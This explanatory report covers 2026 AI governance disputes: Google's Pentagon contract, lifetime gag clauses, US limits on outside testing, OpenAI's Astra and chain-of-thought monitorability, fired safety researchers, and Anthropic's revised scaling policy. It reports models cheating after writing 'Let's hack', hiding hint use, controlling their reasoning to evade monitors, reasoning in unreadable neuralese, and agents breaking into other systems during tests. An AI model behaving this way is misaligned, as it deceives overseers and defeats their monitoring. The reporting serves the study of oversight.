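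The first standard tries to define human control more precisely than Google's contract apparently does. Having a person approve every target is not enough if the system recommends targets faster than she can judge them. If two officers divide 300 targets between them and each works for ten hours, they have four minutes for each target. If the system recommends 3,000, they have 24 seconds. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the BBC that reviewers who face hundreds of targets in a short time can hardly check them for errors. Turner's framework includes the time per decision among the factors to examine in each case but sets no minimum.

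A seven-person Review Body, appointed by the company's chief scientist, would check contracts against the standards. Four members would come from AI research, two would come from the division that sells to the public sector, and one would be an independent expert. The body would have ten business days, extendable by ten, to review a contract that might break a standard. It could not block a contract. If the chief executive rejected its finding, the company would count the decision in a yearly report to all employees who work on AI. Executives would have to give 30 days' notice before changing the body, and disclose any unresolved findings.

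Turner designed his proposal for a company that would resist it. He gave the sales division seats, kept delays short and included clauses he was prepared to give up in negotiation. The most demanding part restricts where the model runs. Applications that fall under either standard would have to stay on servers where the company can monitor and suspend them. Models could run on sealed networks only if researchers had removed their ability to select targets or profile people. Although the Review Body's powers look mild, Google would probably have had to turn down much of the Pentagon's classified work. Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have refused these terms, and thinks Google should then have walked away.

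He reasoned that Google could ignore a hundred ordinary engineers but not a few people it could hardly replace. The most important was Dean, then Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini project, who had publicly opposed the use of AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner approached him and others in this order:

1. In February, Dean suggested that Turner write to Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. None of them replied.
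2. About 250 employees signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. In March Dean signed the court brief supporting Anthropic, along with other Google researchers.
3. On 17 March Turner had lunch with Dean and suggested that he lead the Review Body. Dean did not take up the idea. Turner keeps the rest of the conversation private.
4. On 1 April he wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy employees evaluate the framework. They did not reply at first. One then referred him to more junior colleagues, who liked it but said an answer would take months. When Turner explained that time was short, the senior employees stopped answering.

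He also looked for help outside Google. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist well known for opposing autonomous weapons, agreed at a conference in Paris to seek a statement from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Russell chairs the association's steering committee. The association promised its members a vote but never held one. Yoshua Bengio, another prominent researcher, declined to make a statement and gave no reason.

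Senior managers kept telling Turner that leadership shared his concerns and would not sign a classified AI contract. He disagreed, and sent some of them a memo listing the pressures on Google, including its government contracts and antitrust cases. More than 600 employees then signed a letter asking Pichai to reject classified AI contracts. Google signed one anyway and never announced it to staff, and Turner learned about it from a group chat.

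Turner's account is first-hand for his own meetings and messages, and he names nearly everyone involved, but it is weaker on what executives did when he was not there. He infers from the lack of binding limits in the final contract that Dean never threatened to resign, but Dean may have made the threat without success. Dean announced in August that he was leaving to start a company with three colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), and Turner says no public information connects this with the Pentagon. The two policy employees may have had a legitimate reason for their silence. But Hassabis had asked for an evaluation, and Turner never received one, so the proposal failed without anyone telling him what was wrong with it.

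The 2018 protest succeeded and the 2026 one failed, partly because Google had more to lose by refusing in 2026. Refusing in 2018 meant giving up a contract, but by 2026 Google's leaders had just watched the government try to cut a competitor off from its customers. None of the accounts shows that officials threatened Google directly, and they may not have needed to. The 2026 protest did have some effect, since the New York Times reported that the researchers' support for Anthropic had added to Pentagon officials' doubts about Google.

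Hassabis distrusts arrangements like the Review Body because he thinks a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He prefers to take part in the decisions himself. He had earlier tried to give DeepMind a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused. Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure as a board member, with more money at stake and nobody checking his decisions. Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse, but the terms Google signed show no visible sign of that.

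### Resignations and a lifetime ban on criticism

Turner left because of the agreement. He knew of one other person who had done so by July, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system. Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that current and former employees described a bruising internal fight over defence contracts. In October, two more DeepMind researchers publicly explained why they had resigned.

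Kirsch, a senior research scientist, doubted that Google could oversee what the military did with its models. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned after three years over the company's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries. She cited the April agreement and Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. She told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation.

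Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and usage policies. It also said that staff have dedicated channels for raising concerns and that it forbids retaliation, according to the Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. Turner had raised his concerns in a message to the chief executive. He got no answer, though he reports no retaliation.

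The resignations revealed another restriction. On 21 October Kirsch published a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for whistleblowing, and that he had complained about it formally in September but nothing had changed. Liguori said that in principle she could never criticise Google again. Other British employees then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, which relays reporting by the Washington Post.

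Under British law, such a clause can't stop a worker from disclosing information in the public interest that tends to show, for example, a crime or a danger to health and safety. But the law may not protect someone who objects only that a lawful contract is unwise or that leadership ignored a good proposal. A researcher would need legal advice to know whether the law protected her criticism. One employee told the Post that if Google can't enforce the clause, its purpose must be to intimidate people.

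On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had removed the restriction on former employees from new hires' contracts. Existing contracts stayed the same. The executive's assurance offers some protection, but a later executive could withdraw it more easily than they could reverse a change to the contract. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2024, when its former employees could lose vested equity if they criticised the company.

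An anonymous DeepMind employee warned that if the people who object keep leaving, Google will replace them with people who don't mind the military work, and leadership will hear fewer objections next time.

### Government limits on who may use or test a model

The US government has also restricted which people outside a company can use its models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and reports followed that the government had forced it to suspend them, but the evidence is thin. *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, says the government blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. This probably refers to the same event, but the report omits the models' names, the legal basis and the length of the restriction. If the restriction covered use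 inside the company, it could have affected Anthropic's own researchers as well as its customers.

The second report, published by Politico in September, is better documented. It said that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The institute, a government body, tests many companies' models before release, with their consent. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, and described this as its policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

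This was only a request to wait, but a company that had just seen how Anthropic was treated would think carefully before refusing. The official reason is plausible, since some of these models can break into computer systems and a government might reasonably want to secure its own systems before more people have access to the models.

Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* (enikos.gr) reports that the company also said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute's director told Parliament that the institute still had early access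 to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

When outside testers have to wait until after a launch, researchers arguing for a delay lose a source of independent evidence. A government request also gives a company a respectable reason to skip a test it might have preferred to avoid, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the company wanted to run it.

The restriction may have been brief. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), published on 11 October, cites a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed its decision. By then the administration had signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies. But an executive order still lets US agencies assess models' hacking abilities in secret and choose "trusted partners" for early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409’s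 Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* notes that agencies run both processes internally, and calls for them to publish the criteria for choosing partners.

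## OpenAI's Astra and the readability of a model's reasoning

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how a customer could use a finished model, but companies also make safety decisions earlier, when they choose how a model processes information. OpenAI's model Astra, released in September 2026, reportedly has a design that lets it do more of its reasoning before it writes anything down. Such a design could reduce a model's monitorability, meaning how well people or software can tell from its reasoning and actions whether it is about to do harm.

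That summer, some OpenAI researchers had proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed one of them, Mikita Balesni, and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company says the three mishandled sensitive information, but they say this was a pretext.

### Why models write their reasoning down

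A language model consists of layers, each of which processes the output of the layer below. To produce one token, the model runs its input through all the layers once, so the number of layers limits how many calculations it can do one after another. A chain of thought gets around this limit by letting the model write an intermediate result as text, read that text back in at the first layer and continue from there.

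*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this helps with safety. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the text the model writes. On a hard enough task, the model therefore has to write down part of its reasoning. Because it learned from human writing, it mostly does so in words that people understand. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but a monitor can rely on that reasoning less because the models could do those tasks without writing it down.

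Developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and not for its chain of thought, so the chain of thought can contain things that training would have removed from the answer. Some models have written "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and answers. The company tries not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, because a model might then learn to write reasoning that merely looks good. OpenAI has disclosed that it graded some by accident, though it found no clear loss of monitorability.

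A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record even without such pressure. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

Extra text can also mislead a monitor. In a simulation by Britain's AI Security Institute, a newer version of Astra checked records in which the original Astra had broken the rules. The newer version missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's report on the newer model gives neither the number of records nor an explanation, so it is unclear how widely the result applies.

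### Four layers with a depth of eight

Imagine a model with four layers. Normally its input passes through layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 before a token appears, which gives a depth of four. In a model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, the output of a late layer goes back to an earlier one first. If the model runs layers 2 and 3 three times, the path is

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

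and the depth is eight. With $k$ runs, the depth is $2+2k$. Layer 3 hands its results back to layer 2 as long lists of numbers, which researchers call "neuralese" because people can't read them.

If a problem needs 40 layers of processing in a row, the ordinary four-layer model must go through its layers ten times, so it writes nine intermediate tokens before the answer. The looped model needs five passes, so it writes four intermediate tokens, and a monitor has less than half as much to read. Real models write thousands of tokens and don't divide their work this evenly.

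Recurrent depth is attractive because it gets more out of a small model. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports that studies have found looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The loops don't reduce the computation per token, since the looped model in the example runs as many layers per token as an ordinary eight-layer model. The savings have to come from elsewhere, such as storing fewer layers or writing fewer tokens. Kahn adds that the technique has a second commercial advantage, because rivals find it harder to copy a model's reasoning when part of it is hidden. He gives no figure for Astra, so it is hard to say what OpenAI would have lost by doing without the technique.

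### What the 2025 paper asked for

Korbak and Wang worked at the AI Security Institute when they helped write the 2025 paper, and Balesni worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Their co-authors included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The group warned that new architectures might let models reason without writing anything down, which would remove the safety advantage.

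The paper asked developers to do three things:

- Develop good tests of monitorability.
- Publish the results in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model.
- Take the results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model.

For example, a developer might weigh whether to use an architecture without a readable chain of thought and, if it released the model, explain its decision in the system card. The authors also accepted that some loss of monitorability could be worthwhile, such as a small drop caused by a training method that made a model much better aligned.

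This is weaker than a ban, and the paper's authors wrote as individuals who did not necessarily speak for their employers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told his followers in September 2026 that OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry", if the reports about Astra were true. Many safety researchers did think that companies shouldn't give up readable reasoning, but the paper did not commit their employers to keeping it. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides of the argument about Astra had co-written the earlier paper.

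### The report about Astra

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology publication, reported that Astra used recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and another author of the 2025 paper, wrote that this, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

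Pachocki replied within hours. He called the reporting confused and said that the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He agreed that monitorability was getting worse but said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an analysis on an AI safety forum, adds in OpenAI's favour that The Information had itself reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the reasoning legible. It also says that Korbak and Balesni, who still worked at OpenAI, soon made statements similar to Pachocki's. According to Gizmodo, Korbak attributed the decline in monitorability to more intelligent models, not to architecture.

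OpenAI acknowledged the decline in readability in its system card. According to The Stack, Astra's chains of thought contained less incriminating evidence when the model misbehaved, and were often shorter. OpenAI was confident that changes in architecture had not caused the decline.

The company also measured how well models could alter their chains of thought when told to. The better a model is at this, the less dependable its chain of thought is as a record of its reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the results for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

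| Model | Share of instructions followed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI released Astra anyway. Its safety overview said that the worrying findings came largely from tests in which staff told the model to avoid monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as Sol. This defence is relevant because a well-behaved model needs less monitoring. But if the warnings depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from missing evidence rather than better behaviour.

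### Testing the factor of two

Pachocki argues convincingly that looping isn't special in itself, because an ordinary eight-layer model does as much processing between tokens as the looped four-layer model. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka similarly argued that a larger ordinary model would also need to write less. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard tasks.

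The figure is less informative about how much has changed, because it compares Astra with a model released three years earlier rather than with Sol, the model used in the system card's safety comparison. If "within a factor of two" covers shallower models as well as deeper ones, Sol could have half GPT-4's depth and Astra twice GPT-4's depth, which would make Astra four times as deep as Sol.

A modest increase in depth may also have a large effect. *How concerned should we be* cites experiments on publicly available models, in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of the tasks that a model could do without a chain of thought. By that rule, doubling the number of layers would multiply the length by

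$$2^{\ln 2/\ln 1.3} \approx 6.$$

The experiments had confounding factors, and rerunning the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Still, "a factor of two" could produce something like a factor of six, so it may be less reassuring than it sounds.

Outside researchers have since measured what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that the model probably succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test suite. The researchers' earlier median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The AI Security Institute estimated about 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

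According to Subramani, who published his own informal test, previous models managed two or three minutes, and that figure had been doubling about once a year. Going from 3 minutes to 30 takes 3.3 doublings, or more than three years at the old rate.

Subramani at first suspected that OpenAI had trained Astra on the test problems, so he wrote new questions that require several facts in sequence. One began with the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. The model had to identify him, count the letters in his surname and find the element with that atomic number, all before writing its first word. Astra was right in all 20 attempts and Sol in 30%. When the question described Belgrade as the capital farthest down the Danube instead of naming it, Astra was right 70% of the time and Sol never was.

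Across 24 prompts and 540 attempts per model, Astra never did worse than Sol. Subramani estimates that Astra can link four or five steps and Sol two or three. He now suspects that loops are especially good for hidden reasoning, perhaps because they give the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. His test can't confirm this, since it covered only two models, which may differ in many other ways. The test also used trivia questions, which are very different from planning sabotage.

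Greenblatt raised a different worry, that the number of times the loop runs might be a "dial" that OpenAI has set low but could turn up later. In the four-layer example, running the loop 30 times would give a depth of 62 without adding any layers. An ordinary model of that depth would need 58 new layers and would be much more expensive to train. It is uncertain whether running the loop more times would help much. *How concerned should we be* guesses that Astra runs its loop three or four times. It describes one small research model that benefited from 64 runs, and others that became unreliable when they ran the loop more times than they had in training.

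Some looped designs let the early runs on a new token use stored results from later runs on previous tokens, so hidden reasoning can continue from one token to the next. Pachocki's short statement does not rule out this kind of reasoning, which he would have missed if he counted only the depth for a single token.

His reply therefore answers the most alarming interpretation, that Astra can reason at great length without writing its reasoning down, but it is poor evidence of how much hidden reasoning has increased. The outside tests suggest a large increase over Sol, whatever the cause.

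Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed measuring how much computation a model can do between points where its information must pass through natural language. A limit on this amount would apply equally to looped and ordinary models. An independent auditor could in principle check whether a model meets the limit, but would need to know its architecture, which companies guard closely.

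### What OpenAI found in November

In September, Pachocki followed his short reply with *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay on the dangers of systems smarter than people. The Stack reports that he called on other laboratories to work together on alignment and monitoring.

On 10 November he and 14 co-authors published a more technical study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Korbak, one of the co-authors, had done his share of the work while still at OpenAI. The study used two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control what it writes in one.

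Some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, as did base models that were better at predicting text before any training in reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Pachocki and his co-authors conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

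The study partly supports both sides. Its findings on scale support OpenAI's claim that monitorability would decline even without new architectures, but it also supports the critics' claim that architecture matters. The study need not contradict the system card, since a change in architecture can matter in general and still have had little effect on Astra.

The study's measures are imperfect. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at avoiding monitors in some separate tests. This control is therefore a warning sign rather than proof of deception.

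Inc. Russia also explains the alignment tax. OpenAI had found earlier that a fairly small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more compute. In an invented example, the large model writes 1,000 tokens at 10 units of compute each, for a total of 10,000. The small model writes 8,000 tokens at 2 units each, for a total of 16,000. The company gets eight times as much reasoning to inspect but uses 60% more compute per answer, and its customers wait longer.

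If models write down less of their reasoning, OpenAI also gets less safety from the roughly 20% extra compute it uses for monitoring.

Gizmodo reports that OpenAI promised in Astra's system card not to accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit", which it did not define. Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra, released later in the autumn, harder to monitor than the original in some tests. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting this, but without a published limit, outsiders can't tell how close the newer model comes to it, and staff who want to hold back the next model have no agreed number to cite.

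### The staff proposal

The fullest account of the internal debate is a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It relies on interviews with the dismissed researchers, statements from OpenAI, and unnamed people familiar with the matter.

In summer 2026 Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid models that reason at length without writing the reasoning down. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from seeing a model's intermediate reasoning.

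Balesni said he shared the proposal with colleagues and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, whom the report does not name. After OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. So he got the proposal to people with real power, which many of the ethics workers in the interview studies never managed to do.

It is much less clear what they did with the proposal, since the Journal reports neither an approval nor a refusal. OpenAI was already assessing Astra's hacking abilities by 7 August, so the proposal probably came too late to change that model's design. Astra also may not have violated such an agreement, because it still writes a chain of thought, but that would depend on how much hidden reasoning the agreement allowed.

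In October OpenAI's research leaders publicly agreed with the dismissed researchers that preserving monitorability "requires an industrywide commitment, including from OpenAI". As far as is known, leadership has not adopted the proposal's text, but this evidence suggests that it left the proposal unanswered rather than refused it.

### METR's access and the search for a leak

While Balesni was promoting the proposal, OpenAI was investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, examine internal records with Redwood Research's help. Staff disagreed about how much METR should see. OpenAI says Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would get too little access.

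Leadership settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak the main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the records. Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

Glaese's concern was legitimate, because a competitor could benefit from a description of OpenAI's architecture. But an assessor who can't see the architecture can't check a claim about a model's depth. Anthropic set a similar limit in October, when it excluded model architectures from the information it would share with METR's staff.

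Disagreements over access continued after the inquiry. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of what METR could publish about a later pilot project. Exame reports that OpenAI also temporarily restricted the AI Security Institute to using OpenAI's own models to process full chains of thought. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Models from the same family may share blind spots, so this restriction could affect the findings as well as their presentation.

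Within weeks of The Information's story, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the three researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

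Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. The researchers also deny being its source, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. No public evidence identifies the source.

### Reasons for the dismissals

The three researchers say OpenAI gave them no written explanation of what information they had mishandled. Their accounts of what they heard come from the Journal's report and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

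| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a normal security precaution |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked secrets | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
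| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents, according to his post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety above the company's short-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

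OpenAI denies this. It says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that they had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself.

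OpenAI's motive is unclear. The company had a valuable secret and had just suffered a leak, and disappearing messages prevent an employer from checking what staff have shared. But OpenAI has not published the specific violations, and Korbak had argued for more outside access than leadership wanted to give. A real breach of the rules and irritation with outspoken staff could both have contributed.

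Korbak and Balesni had publicly backed Pachocki's explanation of Astra a month before. This makes it less likely that OpenAI was punishing public criticism of the model, but it reveals little about what the two argued inside the company. The most useful evidence would be the investigators' written findings and a comparison with the other employees they questioned. If some of those employees had also used Signal for work and kept their jobs, OpenAI's explanation would look weaker.

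The three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership and its Safety and Security Committee on 8 October. They said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, and that colleagues were now afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promises on outside evaluators, preserve monitorability and let its safety researchers talk openly with safety researchers elsewhere. An unnamed research leader at OpenAI had already told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with these recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

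Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. The claim is second-hand and comes from someone in a dispute with the company, and none of those colleagues is quoted by name in these reports. But it is plausible, because researchers who don't know which kinds of conversation led to a dismissal may avoid them all. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would take little effort and would also help OpenAI protect its secrets.

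### An agreement between companies

Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki in September to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. He wrote that others might go further with recurrent depth even if OpenAI did not. As with watermarks, a rule that applied to every company would remove much of the commercial disadvantage of acting alone.

None of the accounts published by late November mentions a signed agreement. A workable agreement would need a precise limit, as Kokotajlo recognised when he asked for "thoughtful technical specifications". A ban on loops would forbid the four-layer model with a depth of eight but allow an ordinary model with a hundred layers, which can hide far more reasoning. A limit on depth would avoid this problem, but the companies would have to let someone inspect their architectures, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not currently disclose.

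## Pause pledges, training pauses and shelved models

An agreement on readable reasoning would bind several companies at once. In 2023 Anthropic promised on its own to pause whenever its safety measures fell behind its models, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their riskiest work anyway, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

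### From a promise to a set of conditions

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level required stricter security and controls on use than the one below. If Anthropic's ability to build models outran its ability to meet these requirements, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, the company called this pledge perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy.

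| | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2 (2024–25) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main commitment | Pause training or delay release if safety measures fall behind | Do not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Keep existing protections, set public safety goals and publish regular risk reports |
| If rivals are less careful | Their dangerous models do not excuse Anthropic's, and it might loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency" | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic recommends stricter measures to the industry but does not commit to taking them alone |
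| When Anthropic must delay | Whenever it cannot meet the required safety level | When a model in training would need a security standard that Anthropic has not yet met | When it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and cannot show that the risk is contained, or when every rival with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic does not yet match |

The May 2025 edition provided for deleting a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) if Anthropic could not secure them, though the company expected to need this rarely.

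The two remaining duties to delay will seldom apply. A "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The first duty applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, so a rival a few months behind is enough to remove it. The second does not apply if even one careless rival has a highly capable model. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors did not match them, but now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

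Version 3.0 also adds a check on leadership. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve other reports themselves. In April 2026 the company gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a report, according to its update log (Anthropic, 2026). The same month it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

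### The argument about rivals

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had pushed for it for about a year. He explains his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay that gives his own views rather than Anthropic's. The old policy implied that Anthropic would protect its most capable models from state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years they would build models that needed this protection. Karnofsky saw no way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should slow down like that while others carried on.

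Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models, Futurism reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also quotes an executive questioning whether unilateral commitments make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This argument depends on how others respond to a pause. Suppose, for illustration, that four developers each independently create a 1% chance of catastrophe in a given year, for a total risk of about 3.9%. If one of them pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 3.0%. The pause increases the total risk only if the other three become more dangerous as a result, each going from 1% to more than about 1.33%. This could happen if the paused company had been supplying safety methods that the others used, or if its absence let a careless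 rival set the pace. But a pause might also reduce risk by alarming governments into restraining every developer. Anthropic gives no estimate of either effect in its policy.

Karnofsky doubts that a pause would alarm anyone, because the evidence of danger is too ambiguous. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Leadership acted cautiously by accepting the burden of the protections before anyone had shown they were necessary. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic had stopped training on the same evidence, most people would have seen it as a false alarm.

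In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) adds that the political climate had turned against regulation and that some of the strictest security measures may be impossible without government help. The company says it could have made the higher safety levels easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

The old rules also gave the company a reason not to find danger. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very burdensome measures, and Karnofsky writes that this put "distortive pressure" on risk assessment. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote the rules, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that it was becoming hard to rule this out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. The decision wasn't necessarily wrong, but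 the people who made it knew what measures the opposite decision could trigger.

### What the critics answered

Few of the prominent critics wanted Anthropic to keep a bad rule merely because it had promised to. Oliver Habryka, who has long argued with Anthropic's staff about its commitments, called the old policy unworkable and agreed that the company should abandon it, but he objects that people had relied on it. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic, and that some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect models from state-backed hackers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi quotes these statements and an older exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, scolded someone for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear.

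Karnofsky concedes much of this. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but he accepts that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". A critic who commented under his essay recalled that other employees had called the policy an explicit commitment, but Karnofsky had not. Another person doubted that he was an exception, because he had written a report titled *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

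Zvi thinks it was better to withdraw the promise openly than to break it quietly before a release. But he argues that Anthropic has made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another, and that "the others are worse" can now justify almost any risk. He also points out that version 2 let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a dangerous threshold without them, while version 3.0 lets Anthropic be the first to cross, a change that the company's explanation tends to obscure.

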